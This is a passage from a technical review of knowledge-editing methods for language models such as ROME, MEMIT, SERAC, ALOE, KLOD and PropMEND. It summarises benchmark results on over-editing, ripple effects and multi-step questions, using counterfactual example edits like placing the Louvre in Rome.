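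CounterFact+ also can't show which part of the added sentence triggers the effect, because the sentence contains both the edited subject and the new object. The extra 26 points could come from the name "Danielle Darrieux", the word "English", or the two together. Three further controls would help distinguish these possibilities: a sentence with only the subject, one with only the new object, and a false statement about someone else.

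### Other questions about the same subject

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing*, tested edited models with prompts that leave out the new object. For example, after an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to New York, they had the model complete "The color of Eiffel Tower is" and checked whether it preferred the right answer over "New York". They also repeated the CounterFact+ test, using 1,683 single edits.

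| Model and method | Rewordings | Other subjects | Other subjects, edited statement added | Same subject, other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, no edit | 17.7 | 82.4 | 62.0 | 79.7 |
| GPT-J, ROME | 99.6 | 80.3 | 30.4 | 11.9 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 95.5 | 81.4 | 38.0 | 25.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, no edit | 9.5 | 87.2 | 64.3 | 92.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, ROME | 99.5 | 82.2 | 52.2 | 29.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, MEMIT | 99.5 | 82.5 | 30.6 | 17.4 |

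The CounterFact+ results for GPT-J are close to the original ones. The losses in the last column are much larger, even though those questions have no added sentence. The subject's name alone is enough to trigger the new answer. With ROME on GPT-J, the new object had an average probability of 48.4% on these unrelated questions, compared with 3.3% for the right answer.

Standard metrics do not detect this failure. In CounterFact, the prompts whose answers should change all name the edited subject, while the neighbourhood prompts, whose answers should stay the same, all name other subjects. A model that answered "Rome" to every prompt containing "Louvre" would get full marks on reliability and generalization and lose nothing on specificity. Some of the near-perfect generalization scores of ROME and MEMIT may therefore come from edited models giving the new answer regardless of which relation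 the prompt asks about.

Wang and colleagues traced the problem to attention. After a ROME edit, some attention heads (the parallel units of an attention module) in later layers draw far more information from the last token of the subject's name than they did before. To test whether this caused the errors, the team copied the unedited model's attention weights into ten consecutive layers of the edited model. The new object's probability fell by 54% in one of the two tests and by 90% in the other, even though the edited MLP was still in place.

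The edit may depend on some of this extra attention. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, trained a single mask that zeroes the same 10% of the edited layer's weights, whichever fact the edit changed. In GPT-2 XL, the mask made the original answer once again more likely than the new one for 82% of ROME edits not used in training. It worked by removing the excess attention in later layers. When the team applied the mask during editing, the edits' success rate dropped from 98% to 38%.

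An edit can succeed without all of this excess attention to its subject. Wang and colleagues added a penalty to ROME that applies only to attention heads whose attention to the edited subject exceeds the highest value in the same layer before the edit. On GPT-J, this raised specificity from 11.9% to 27.8% on other questions about the subject, and from 30.4% to 49.4% on the CounterFact+ prompts. Generalization fell by about three points and reliability by a tenth of a point. Even with the penalty, specificity on other questions about the subject remained far below the unedited model's 79.7%.

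### Which facts cause and suffer damage

It is hard to find out why some edits to real language models do more damage than others, because nobody knows exactly which facts a model has learned. Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Side Effects of Rank-One Knowledge Editing*, avoided this problem by training small GPT-2-style models on invented facts. The facts covered 200 entities and 50 relations, each with five interchangeable names, and every fact was a sequence of three tokens. In one version of the data, all links between entities were equally likely, while in the other, a few entities had many links and most had few, as in the real world. After the models had learned about 99% of the facts, the researchers edited the models with ROME.

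The models kept at least 99% of facts that had the same relation as the edit but a different subject. They kept between 17% and 57% of the other facts about the edited subject, depending on the model, and models with more layers lost more of them.

The dot-product rule explains part of this, since prompts about the same subject have similar inputs at the edited layer. In a 6-layer model, the edit's effect on the layer's output was about five times as large for facts about the same subject as for facts about other subjects with the same relation. In a 24-layer model, it was only 1.25 times as large (5.9 against 4.7). But the model still retained the facts about other subjects, so the way later layers respond must also matter.

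Takahashi and colleagues then looked for properties that go with large side effects.

| Property | Finding | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Number of facts about the edited subject | More facts, more damage | Correlation of 0.82 to 0.94 where links were uneven, about 0.3 where they were even |
| How far the edit moves the subject's vector | Larger move, more damage | Correlation of about 0.3 to 0.7 in five models, none in the sixth |
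| Similarity of another fact's relation to the edited one | Damaged facts had more similar relations | Same direction in all six models |
| Crowding of answers in the model's vector space | Damaged facts had slightly more crowded answers | Tiny differences in most models, reversed in one |

The way the team measured damage helps explain the correlation with the number of facts. They used the fall in the model's accuracy, which can be larger for a subject with 40 facts than for one with ten, even if each fact is equally likely to be damaged. The result still matters in practice because people are more likely to correct facts about well-known subjects.

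Damaged facts also had more "distorted" representations, meaning that a small change in the subject's vector led to a large change at the model's output. This measure can't serve as an early warning, because it uses the vectors after the edit. A fact whose answer has changed tends to score high simply because the output moved.

The link with similar relations is harder to apply to real facts. If an edit changes the Louvre's city, the most similar relations probably include its country, which should change too. The invented facts had no such logical connections, so every change counted as damage. The study also tested only ROME, using small models and single-token names.

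The form of the edit request could matter too. In *"Why" Has the Least Side Effect on Model Editing*, Pan, Chen and colleagues (2024) used MEMIT to insert answers to news questions, 80 for each of eight question types such as "who", "where" and "why". They measured the side effects with multiple-choice science questions, so their results concern general ability rather than answers about similar facts. When edits were made one at a time, Llama 2 7B's accuracy fell to around 50% after five edits of any type. After ten edits, it fell again for "which" and "what" questions, and it later did so for every other type except "why".

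The team thinks this is because answers to "why" questions are full sentences, which suit a model trained to continue text, while most other answers are names or numbers. If so, accuracy depends on the length and form of the answer rather than on the question word itself, but the study didn't vary these separately. In GPT-2 XL, accuracy dropped immediately to its lowest level for every question type, so the pattern may not hold for other models either.

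### A gate that decides whether an edit applies

A weight edit has some effect on almost every prompt. SERAC avoids this by leaving the model's weights alone and checking each question against a list of edits. It has three parts: the stored edits, a classifier, and a small second language model trained to answer questions in the light of a given edit. The classifier $g$ estimates the probability that question $x$ lies in the scope of each edit $z_i$, and the highest value decides which model answers:

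$$\text{answer}(x) = \begin{cases} \text{original model}(x) & \text{if } \max_i g(z_i, x) < 0.5 \\ \text{second model}(z_{i^*}, x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $z_{i^*}$ is the edit with the highest score. If the Louvre edit scores 0.9 for "Where would I go to see the Louvre?", the second model answers. If it scores 0.2 for a question about the Eiffel Tower, the original model answers as before.

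In the paper that introduced SERAC, Mitchell and colleagues applied ten edits to T5-large at once and tested the results with difficult questions. Some questions had answers that followed logically from an edit. Others closely resembled an edit but had answers that the edit should not have changed.

| Method | Edit succeeds | Other answers change |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 32.1% | 10.9% |
| MEND | 47.8% | 25.5% |
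| SERAC | 91.3% | 2.8% |
| SERAC's classifier, original model answers | 27.8% | 2.7% |

In the last row, the classifier found the relevant edit and placed it in the original model's prompt, but that model hadn't been trained to use it, so a good gate alone is not enough.

Most of SERAC's remaining errors came from the classifier that decides whether an edit applies. On difficult in-scope questions, the classifier was right 85.5% of the time, while the second model answered 98.7% correctly when it received the right edit. Fact-checking was harder because claims can differ only in a number, such as 105,000 or 111,000 deaths from Covid. On that task, the classifier correctly rejected 70.6% of the closest out-of-scope claims.

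The method needed little extra memory. Each edit took about 3 kilobytes, and the extra networks raised T5-large's memory use from 2.96 to 3.47 gigabytes. However, a much smaller model writes every answer that falls under an edit. This mattered little for short factual answers, but it could matter for a long or complicated question that involves an edited fact. The gate can also miss questions in an unfamiliar form, as SERAC's did with blanks and pronouns.

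Gates that rely on shared words make the opposite error, applying an edit to unrelated prompts. *Resolving Lexical Bias in Model Editing* (2024) found that unrelated prompts with many of the same words as an edit have internal representations close to the edit's. The paper reduced these errors by training a small network to push those representations apart, but some errors remained.

Li, Xu and Xu (2026), in *ALOE*, published in September, built the gate into the model itself. Their method adds two vectors per edit to one MLP layer. The address $v_i$ determines which inputs the edit affects, and the write direction $u_i$ carries the new fact. For an input $h$, the layer's output becomes

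$$Wh + \sum_i g_i(h)\,u_i, \qquad g_i(h) = \phi\!\left(\alpha_i\left(\frac{v_i \cdot h}{\|h\|} - \tau_i\right)\right)$$

The function $\phi$ rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and is exactly 0 for inputs well below the threshold $\tau_i$. The number $\alpha_i$ sets how sharply the gate opens. With $\tau = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 40$, three inputs of equal length might behave like this:

| Prompt | Match with the address | Effect of an ordinary weight edit | Effect with ALOE's gate |
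|---|---|---|---|
| Edit request | 0.80 | 100% | 100% |
| Unusual rewording | 0.45 | 56% | 12% |
| Similar fact | 0.30 | 38% | 0% |

The ordinary edit's effect is proportional to the match, so the similar fact gets over a third of the full shift. The gate removes that shift entirely, but also most of the effect on the rewording.

ALOE learns its addresses from rewordings, unrelated prompts, and questions about other relations of the same subject. It then adjusts them to the internal states that arise when the model generates its own text. The ALOE paper tested the method on Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, with edits accumulating to between 839 and 1,301 facts. Reliability was 95.5% to 99.9% and specificity was 98.1% to 100%, but generalization was only 21.7% to 47.2%.

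On 256 edits to Llama 3.1, the right gate had an average opening of 0.86 for the original requests and 0.06 for rewordings. Most of the failures on rewordings therefore occurred because the edit never switched on. These tests required the model to write the exact answer, a stricter standard than CounterFact's comparison of two probabilities, but other methods did better on rewordings under the same rule. These are the results for Llama 2 7B:

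| Dataset | ALOE, generalization | ALOE, specificity | AlphaEdit, generalization | AlphaEdit, specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 28.9 | 98.2 | 12.9 | 83.8 |
| KnowEdit | 47.2 | 100 | 80.1 | 100 |
| zsRE | 46.4 | 100 | 89.1 | 100 |

On KnowEdit and zsRE, AlphaEdit protected other answers as well as ALOE did, and its edits carried over to far more rewordings. ALOE's advantage is clearer on Llama 3.1, where AlphaEdit's specificity was between 32.5% and 57.8%.

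Li and colleagues also tested the addresses on questions about the same subject. The right edit scored higher than 16 alternatives with other relations in 85.8% of cases, compared with 31.2% when they used the model's raw internal states. This suggests that ALOE could limit the damage ROME does to answers about the same subject, but the test did not measure the edited model's answers.

### Preserving the probabilities of other answers

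The ordinary fine-tuning loss depends only on the probability of the new answer, not on how the other answers share the rest. Suppose that after "The Louvre is in the city of", a model gives "Paris" 90%, "London" 9% and "Rome" 1%. An edit that raises "Rome" to 85% leaves 15% for the other two. If they keep their old proportions, "Paris" gets 13.6% and "London" 1.4%. An edit that gives "London" 14% and "Paris" 1% has the same loss, but needlessly reverses the order of those two answers. Over thousands of edits to shared weights, such changes can add up and alter answers to other questions.

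Jeong, Kim and Kang (2026), in *KLOD*, published in August, changed the loss to prevent this. It has three terms:

$$L = L_{\text{odds}} + 0.6\,L_{\text{other}} + 1.2\,L_{\text{prefix}}$$

- $L_{\text{odds}}$ pushes up the new answer's probability $p$, but stops at 85%. It equals $\max\left(0,\ \log\frac{0.85}{0.15} - \log\frac{p}{1-p}\right)$, which is 1.73 when $p$ is 50% and 0 once $p$ reaches 85%. The ordinary loss keeps pushing towards 100%.
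- $L_{\text{other}}$ leaves the new answer out, rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to one, and measures their KL divergence from the unedited model's. In the example, it is zero if "Paris" and "London" keep their proportions.
- $L_{\text{prefix}}$ is the KL divergence for tokens inside the prompt, where nothing ought to change.

$L_{\text{other}}$ leaves out the new answer because a penalty on all the probabilities would work against the edit itself. When the team replaced $L_{\text{other}}$ with such a penalty, specificity on CounterFact fell from 41.3% to 32.9%. Neither version included the prefix term.

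The main test involved 3,000 edits to one layer. The table compares KLOD with LocFT-BF, a fine-tuning method that uses the same training procedure but the ordinary loss. Specificity here is the percentage of predicted tokens that stay the same after editing on prompts about other facts, so an unedited model scores 100.

| Model, dataset and method | Reliability | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
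| Llama 3 8B, CounterFact, LocFT-BF | 99.8 | 55.8 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3 8B, CounterFact, KLOD | 99.7 | 47.4 | 44.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, CounterFact, LocFT-BF | 99.6 | 55.2 | 8.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, CounterFact, KLOD | 99.6 | 68.1 | 29.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, zsRE, LocFT-BF | 99.9 | 89.2 | 51.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, zsRE, KLOD | 99.9 | 86.9 | 86.5 |

KLOD is a large improvement on ordinary fine-tuning, but more than half of the neighbouring predictions on CounterFact still changed. The gain lasted in a longer zsRE test, where specificity after 150,000 edits was around 60% with KLOD and 30% with LocFT-BF. KLOD takes longer, at 0.37 seconds per edit on Llama compared with 0.16, because it needs the unedited model's probabilities as a reference.

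Jeong and colleagues also examined what the changed predictions became. On CounterFact with Llama, KLOD changed 55.3% of predictions on neighbourhood prompts: 12.0% switched to the new answer from the edit that the prompt belonged to, and 43.2% switched to something else. On zsRE, almost none of the changes were to the edit's own answer. A test that looks only for "Rome" spreading to other landmarks would miss most of this damage. Some of the other changes may still be over-editing, since an answer from any of the other 2,999 edits would also count as "something else".

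### Trading generalization for specificity

According to the dot-product rule, a weight edit that affects more rewordings of a prompt also tends to affect more facts similar to the edited one. For example, raising KLOD's probability threshold from 85% to almost 100% on CounterFact with Llama increased generalization from 47.4% to 62.4% but lowered specificity from 44.8% to 19.5%. When the threshold was below 40%, the edits themselves often failed.

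ALOE is at the cautious end of this range and ROME is at the other. The right choice depends on the use. Someone correcting a company's address might accept an edit that fails on unusual phrasings, while someone removing a dangerous error would want the edit to work however users ask, even if it changes a few answers to similar questions.

The trade-off between specificity and generalization varies, though. Adding $L_{\text{other}}$ to KLOD's other two terms lowered Llama's generalization by about five points but raised its specificity from 9.2% to 44.8%. On Qwen2.5, KLOD beat ordinary fine-tuning by 13 points on generalization and 21 on specificity.

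## Whether an edit carries over to what follows from it

Protecting a model's other answers from an edit can go too far, because some of them should change. If an edit moves the Louvre to Rome, the model's answer for the country it is in should change to Italy. An edited model is coherent if all the answers that depend on the new fact change with it and no others do. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, call these further changes ripple effects. Some edits have many more than others. Moving Rome from Italy to France would change the Colosseum's country, the language spoken in Rome and much else, while giving the musician Prince another sibling would change very little.

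### One edit and its consequences

Suppose a model is edited to place the Louvre in Rome. A two-step question might then be "In which country is the city where the Louvre stands?" To answer it, the model has to combine the edited fact (the Louvre is in Rome) with an unedited one (Rome is in Italy). The question doesn't mention Rome, which is the bridge between the two facts.

A reversed question starts from the object of the edited fact, for example "Famous museums in Rome include the". After an edit that places the Louvre in Rome, "Louvre" should be one of the right answers, along with the museums already there.

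A second edit might then move the *Mona Lisa* to Madrid, while the model still places the painting in the Louvre. The Louvre can't be in Rome and contain the *Mona Lisa* if the painting is in Madrid, so one of the three facts must be dropped. If the latest edit takes precedence and the painting stays in its museum, the Louvre must be in Madrid. But it would be just as reasonable to keep the Louvre in Rome and conclude that the painting is no longer there.

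For stranger edits, nobody can list the consequences. Hase and colleagues ask what a model should conclude if the moon were made of cheese. One possible conclusion is that the Apollo missions brought back cheese and the public was told it was rock. They also point out that the right conclusion depends on the model's other beliefs, which no editing study they knew of had checked.

To get undisputed answers, they built an artificial world and trained a language model from scratch on sentences about it. In this world, where a person was educated makes certain occupations more likely. A Bayesian model fitted to the same data gave the exact probability each answer should have after an edit. The edited language model's probabilities consistently differed from the Bayesian model's, so disputable test answers can't be the only reason edits look incoherent.

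### RippleEdits

Cohen and colleagues built the RippleEdits benchmark from Wikidata, using 2,000 recent facts, 1,000 random ones and 1,000 about popular subjects. It has six kinds of test. These are the examples for an edit that makes Nicholas Carminowe a sibling of Prince:

| Test | Example | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Who is Nicholas Carminowe's sibling? | Prince |
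| Two steps, starting from the subject | What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | Includes Carminowe's |
| Two steps, through the subject | Who is a sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Includes Carminowe |
| Another name for the subject | Who is a sibling of Prince Roger Nelson? | Includes Carminowe |
| Other answers to the same question | Who else is a sibling of Prince? | Tyka Nelson, as before |
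| Other relations | Who is Prince's mother? | As before |

The in-context method in these tests placed a single sentence beginning "Imagine that" before the question, with no demonstrations. The table gives accuracy on the random facts.

| Model and method | Logical generalization | Other relations | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B, ROME | 54.3 | 38.9 | 48.7 |
| LLaMA 7B, in-context | 71.1 | 69.6 | 82.5 |
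| GPT-NeoX 20B, ROME | 61.6 | 50.7 | 58.3 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B, in-context | 78.6 | 61.9 | 81.0 |

Across all models and subsets, weight edits averaged between 38% and 66%. In-context editing did better overall, but with recent facts on GPT-NeoX, it correctly answered 29.0% of two-step questions starting from the subject, compared with 54.3% for ROME.

The comparison has some weaknesses. It includes only edits that worked and questions the model could answer beforehand, so each combination of model and method was tested on a different set of cases. The "Imagine that" prompt also signals that the model should reason from an assumption, while a weight edit gives no such signal.

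Edits carried over less well for popular subjects. On GPT-J, ROME scored 53.8% on logical generalization for random facts and 5.5% for popular ones, perhaps because popular subjects have more facts that need to change.

When an edit failed to carry over, the model usually didn't go back to its original answer. Cohen and colleagues read 200 failures of ROME on LLaMA. In 45%, the model gave a non-answer such as "unknown" or "a mystery". In 34.5% it wrote something wrong or unrelated, and in 20.5% it gave the original answer. With in-context editing, 71% of the failures were non-answers.

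### MQuAKE

Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *MQuAKE*, focused on questions that take two to four steps to answer. They took chains of facts from Wikidata, kept those in which GPT-J gave every fact correctly, and had ChatGPT write three questions for each chain. A model passes if it answers any of the three correctly. One part of the benchmark uses edits that insert false facts, and the other uses real changes between April 2021 and April 2023.

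The false edits can be very odd. One makes James Watt the creator of the film *WALL-E*, and another moves the University of Glasgow to Beijing. The question is in which city the employer of *WALL-E*'s creator has its headquarters, and the two edits change the expected answer from Emeryville to Beijing.

These results are for GPT-J with one chain edited at a time. In the last column, the prompt included examples of step-by-step reasoning.

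| Edits and method | All single facts recalled | Multi-step questions | Multi-step, reasoning in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| False edits, none applied | 100 | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| False edits, MEND | 60.4 | 8.0 | 11.7 |
| False edits, ROME | 84.6 | 7.4 | 19.9 |
| False edits, MEMIT | 91.3 | 7.0 | 11.8 |
| Real changes, none applied | 100 | 34.3 | 46.8 |
| Real changes, MEND | 98.5 | 16.0 | 38.2 |
| Real changes, ROME | 97.7 | 0.3 | 11.3 |
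| Real changes, MEMIT | 98.9 | 0.3 | 4.8 |

After MEMIT edited real changes into GPT-J, the model could state every fact in 98.9% of the chains but answered almost none of the questions that combined those facts. Step-by-step reasoning helped most with MEND, bringing the edited model within nine points of the unedited one. Zhong and colleagues suggest that MEND is especially good at editing certain relations, such as heads of state. This is plausible because the real changes cover only six relations.

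They also introduced MeLLo, the method that searches a store of edits at each step. With MeLLo, GPT-J correctly answered 38.9% of the false-edit questions when one chain was edited at a time, but 14.2% when the store held the edits for 3,000 chains. GPT-3.5's accuracy on questions about real changes fell much less with a large store, from 91.1% to 85.5%.

In September 2024, the team had to correct its set of 3,000 chains because some of the edits conflicted with each other.

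### Edits that contradict each other

In *Unveiling the Pitfalls of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) deliberately created such conflicts. In one example, a first edit changes Marie's husband from Pierre to Jacques, and a second changes Jacques's wife from Marie to Maurice. They assume that the latest edit takes precedence, so "Marie's husband is Jacques" should no longer hold.

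In another kind of conflict, similar to the *Mona Lisa* example, one edit sets the language of *Hamlet* to French, and the next sets Shakespeare's writing language to German. The test keeps Shakespeare as the author of *Hamlet*, so the expected language of the play is German.

The table shows results for GPT-J. The first column is a control in which the second edit answers the same question again. The next two columns cover reversed edits like those about Marie and Jacques. The last shows how far the model's probability fell for the fact that should have stayed fixed, such as *Hamlet*'s authorship.

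| Method | Same question edited twice, newer fact wins | Reversed edit, newer fact wins | Reversed edit, fall in the old fact's probability | Loss on the fixed fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 100 | 4.2 | 97.2 | 90.0 |
| MEND | 95.9 | 6.4 | 60.7 | 43.0 |
| ROME | 99.8 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 81.0 |
| MEMIT | 99.6 | 0.0 | −1.2 | 64.5 |

The reversed results are for what Li and colleagues call the implicit test. ROME and MEMIT tie each edit to its subject, which is Marie for the first edit and Jacques for the second, so the second edit barely changed the first and the model kept both. Fine-tuning weakened the old fact but rarely replaced it with the new one.

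The losses in the last column count as damage because, under the test's rules, *Hamlet*'s authorship should not change. Giving up that fact would also remove the contradiction, but it seems unlikely that the models were doing this, since a weight update contains no step that checks facts against each other.

Li and colleagues also took questions with several right answers, such as which awards a person has received, replaced one right answer with a wrong one, and then restored it. Ideally, the model would return to its original state. With MEMIT on GPT-J, 72.0% of the other right answers were less probable than before the edits on the harder half of the test, and 56.9% on the easier half.

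Part of this loss occurs because the second edit pushes one award's probability towards 100%, which leaves less for the rest, and the measure counts any fall, however small. Giving MEMIT three correct answers as joint targets lowered the harder figure to 3.8%, but the edits' success rate dropped from 99.7% to 80.3%.

### Training an editor on consequences

MEND's original training loss rewards the right answer to a reworded prompt, so its editor has no reason to learn anything about consequences. PropMEND, from Liu and colleagues, uses questions that follow from the new fact instead:

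$$L_e = -\frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P} \log p_{\tilde W}(a_i \mid q_i)$$

Here $q_i$ is one of $P$ questions about the consequences and $a_i$ is its answer. For the Louvre edit, one question could be which country the museum is in. The editor still computes the weight change from the new fact alone. Training then uses the questions to evaluate that change.

Liu and colleagues made two further changes. They computed the initial gradient from every word of the new fact, not just the answer, and they edited layers below the top three that MEND edits.

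Liu and colleagues first tested PropMEND on RippleEdits with a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model. In 31.9% of the test questions about consequences and unchanged facts, the answer appears word for word in the edit, so a model can answer correctly by copying. They therefore scored these questions separately.

| Method | Answer appears in the edit | Answer does not appear |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 11.6 | 9.2 |
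| Fact placed in the prompt | 36.7 | 22.4 |
| Fine-tuning all weights on the fact | 76.0 | 7.8 |
| MEMIT | 22.5 | 12.7 |
| MEND | 64.5 | 8.2 |
| PropMEND | 75.7 | 22.4 |

Fine-tuning and MEND did well only on questions that could be answered by copying the edited fact. PropMEND was the only weight edit that matched the in-context result on the other questions, although both methods answered fewer than a quarter of them correctly. Many of the questions are about obscure subjects, and a model can't combine the edited fact with a second fact it never learned.

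For a fairer test, Liu and colleagues wrote short stories that connect invented people and companies to well-known places, works or organizations. In one, Adam Jacobson was born in the United States, spent most of his adult life in South Korea and later lived in China. One question is what currency is used in the country where he was born. They tested a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights on questions involving real-world entities or relations that had appeared in the editor's training data, and on questions involving ones that had not.

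| Method | Both seen in training | New entities | New relations | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 8.0 | 6.8 | 10.5 | 9.1 |
| Story placed in the prompt | 63.1 | 59.4 | 58.6 | 51.9 |
| MEMIT | 16.0 | 16.1 | 13.9 | 9.6 |
| PropMEND | 64.0 | 34.7 | 33.3 | 17.7 |
| PropMEND, larger editor and more data | 98.5 | 42.2 | 42.9 | 17.8 |

PropMEND matched the in-context method on familiar entities and relations. When either was new, its score fell by almost half, while the in-context score barely changed. The larger editor had 3.4 billion weights, more than twice as many as the model it edits, and was trained on 30,000 examples instead of 4,000. With it, the model answered nearly every familiar question, but did no better than with the smaller editor when both the entities and the relations were new. PropMEND seems to have learned how particular kinds of fact carry over, but only a little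 about how facts do so in general.

The training questions account for most of the gain. In a version that edits fewer layers, replacing those questions with rewordings lowered the score on familiar material from 56.7% to 10.6%. All these tests involved one edit at a time and short answers. Liu and colleagues mention that PropMEND tended to make longer answers worse.

### What an edit request leaves open

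Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, published in October, argue that an edit request can't determine how the model will answer new questions. As with fine-tuning on a single example, very different models can fit the same request. Here are three for the Louvre edit:

| Prompt | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Louvre is in the city of | Rome | Rome | Rome |
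| The country where the Louvre stands is | Italy | France | Rome |
| The Louvre first opened in the year | 1793 | 1793 | Rome |

Model A is coherent, model B has learned an isolated sentence and model C over-edits.

In formal terms, an edit fits the model's distribution $P$ to a target distribution $p$ over the text of the edit, by reducing

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, P) = \sum_x p(x) \log \frac{p(x)}{P(x)}$$

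Only texts that occur in the target contribute to the sum. A question that isn't in the edit request has $p(x) = 0$, so it adds nothing, whatever the model answers. A model can therefore fit the target perfectly and still give any answer to the new question. Whether the edit produces model A, B or C depends on everything else about it, such as the weights it starts from, the layers it changes and the size of its steps.

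Ye and colleagues found that the learning rate made a large difference to MEMIT's results. MEMIT uses a rate of 0.5 when it searches for a new internal state for the subject, and many later methods copied this value. This rate produces states much larger than normal ones, and they remain unusual even after MEMIT shrinks them. Lowering the rate to 0.01 and allowing more steps brought the states back into the normal range. With this correction, MEMIT beat MEMIT-LTI, a version with three extra loss terms designed to prevent over-editing, on every measure in the comparison.

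The argument shows that coherence isn't guaranteed, but not that it is unlikely. Models generalize even though any limited set of examples leaves other cases open. Including an edit's consequences in training can leave fewer cases open. Ye and colleagues doubt that editor networks can learn this well, because they think the training would need many well-edited models as examples. PropMEND needed only questions with known answers, but its weak results on unfamiliar material somewhat support their doubts.

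### How often the new object wins where it shouldn't

Ye and colleagues measured over-editing with EVOKE, a collection of false edits based partly on CounterFact and RippleEdits. One edit changes the origin of the musician Spike Hughes from London to Philadelphia. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B gave the new object a higher probability than the right answer.

| Method | Other questions about the subject | Other subjects, same relation | Edited statement placed before another subject's question | Two-step questions |
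|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 2.18 | 10.44 | 30.91 | 6.33 |
| Fine-tuning | 88.21 | 92.22 | 95.95 | 71.29 |
| MEND | 25.98 | 60.12 | 80.86 | 45.26 |
| ROME | 57.42 | 15.50 | 45.16 | 32.60 |
| MEMIT | 72.93 | 18.28 | 72.25 | 43.43 |

After a MEMIT edit, the model preferred the new object on 72.93% of other questions about the same subject. For example, it preferred "Philadelphia" as Spike Hughes's profession. Its error rate on other subjects rose by only about eight percentage points. MEND's errors were more concentrated on other subjects with the same relation, where the error rate rose from 10.44% to 60.12%.

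The difference fits how the methods work, since MEMIT ties an edit to the subject's name and MEND starts from the gradient for the whole request. The third column uses the same set-up as CounterFact+ and should again be compared with the unedited model's 30.91%.

The last column looks just as bad. A model can fail when asked for a food associated with the city Spike Hughes comes from by ranking "Philadelphia" above "cheesesteaks".

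### The same edits in an ordinary chat

Ye and colleagues then asked the edited models the two-step questions as ordinary user messages, without telling them to reason step by step. The models wrote their own answers, and another language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, scored each for factuality on a scale from 0 to 5. A high score means the answer used the new fact and completed the second step correctly. An answer based on the old fact gets 0. The table shows the average scores, converted to a scale of 100.

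| Model | No edit | Fine-tuning | MEND | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 0.5B | 8.4 | 33.0 | 25.2 | 49.6 | 47.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.4 | 17.8 | 9.6 | 55.0 | 52.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 5.0 | 16.6 | 21.6 | 64.6 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 6.4 | 49.6 | 43.0 | 65.8 | 60.8 |

GPT-J edited with ROME, a method from 2022, had answered 7.4% of MQuAKE's questions correctly. In the newer test, Qwen3.5 9B edited with ROME scored 65.8. Most answers received either full marks or none, with 56.7% getting all 5 points and 24.2% getting 0, so the score doesn't mean that the typical answer was two-thirds right. Human raters who scored 100 of the outputs largely agreed with the automatic judge, with a correlation of 0.88 for factuality.

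The result depends heavily on the method. MEND scored only 9.6 on Llama 3.1 8B, about six points above the unedited model. It was also less reliable on rewordings, where the new answer beat the old one in 77.55% of cases, compared with over 99% for ROME and MEMIT. A two-step question is worded very differently from the edit but still contains the subject's name. ROME and MEMIT tie the edit to that name, which causes over-editing but may also help the model find the new fact in a chat.

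Ye and colleagues report a strong link between a model's general ability and its score. Factuality rose from the weakest model to the strongest with ROME and MEMIT, but four models are a small sample. The smallest model came within six points of Llama with ROME, even though Llama has about 16 times as many weights, and it did better than Llama with fine-tuning and MEND.

An edited model can also score high on factuality while inventing details. After MEMIT edited Qwen3.5 to place Wanne-Eickel Central, a German railway station, in Switzerland, the model correctly listed Switzerland's four official languages. It also placed the station in the canton of Aargau, which the edit never mentioned. Another edit changed the original language of *Mariana Pineda*, a Spanish play, to Tamil, and the model then called the work a Tamil epic poem. It is hard to say whether such details are errors or reasonable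 additions to an impossible scenario.

### Why writing out the steps helps

In the chat test, the models usually wrote out their reasoning. Among correct answers from ROME-edited Qwen3.5, 81.3% gave the result of the first step before the final answer. The same was true of 75% of the unedited model's correct answers, so the model usually answers such questions this way even without the edit.

Suppose a model has been edited to place the Louvre in Rome, and someone asks which country the Louvre's city is in. The model may first write that the Louvre is in Rome, which is almost the edit request. With "Rome" now in the text, it only has to add that Rome is in Italy, a fact it could already produce before the edit. Each step is a question that the edited model can answer. If it gets the first right 95% of the time and the second 90%, and the errors are independent, it will get both right about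 86% of the time.

A model that must answer immediately has to do both steps inside its layers. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, November 2026) examined where this goes wrong in three models of 7 to 8 billion weights. After fine-tuning, the models recalled the new fact 97% to 100% of the time, and they already knew 86% to 91% of the second facts. Yet they answered only about 30% of questions that required going from the edited fact to the second one, compared with 51% to 55% when the same questions relied on their original facts.

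Shi found that the second step uses the bridge from the middle layers on. By then, the model's internal state for a phrase such as "the country of which she is a citizen" should represent the new country, but fine-tuning mostly changes the model's final output. In Qwen2.5 7B, the state for such phrases was closer to the new entity than to the old one in 23% of questions before the edit and in only 38% after it. Shi then replaced this state with the one the new entity's name produces. Accuracy on unfinished-sentence versions of the questions rose from 21–28% to about 55% for every training method, so the second step still worked when it received the right input.

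A written intermediate answer supplies that input without any change to the layers, because the model processes the name like any other text. This can also explain part of the gap between the chat results and earlier tests, many of which required the final answer immediately. Ye and colleagues didn't isolate this cause, since their chat test differs from the usual ones in both scoring and format.

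Shi's method, LEGIBLE, instead trains the model to hold the right state internally:

$$L = L_{\text{text}} + 3\left(\frac{\|h_t - e_t\|^2}{\|e_t\|^2} + L_{\text{keep}}\right)$$

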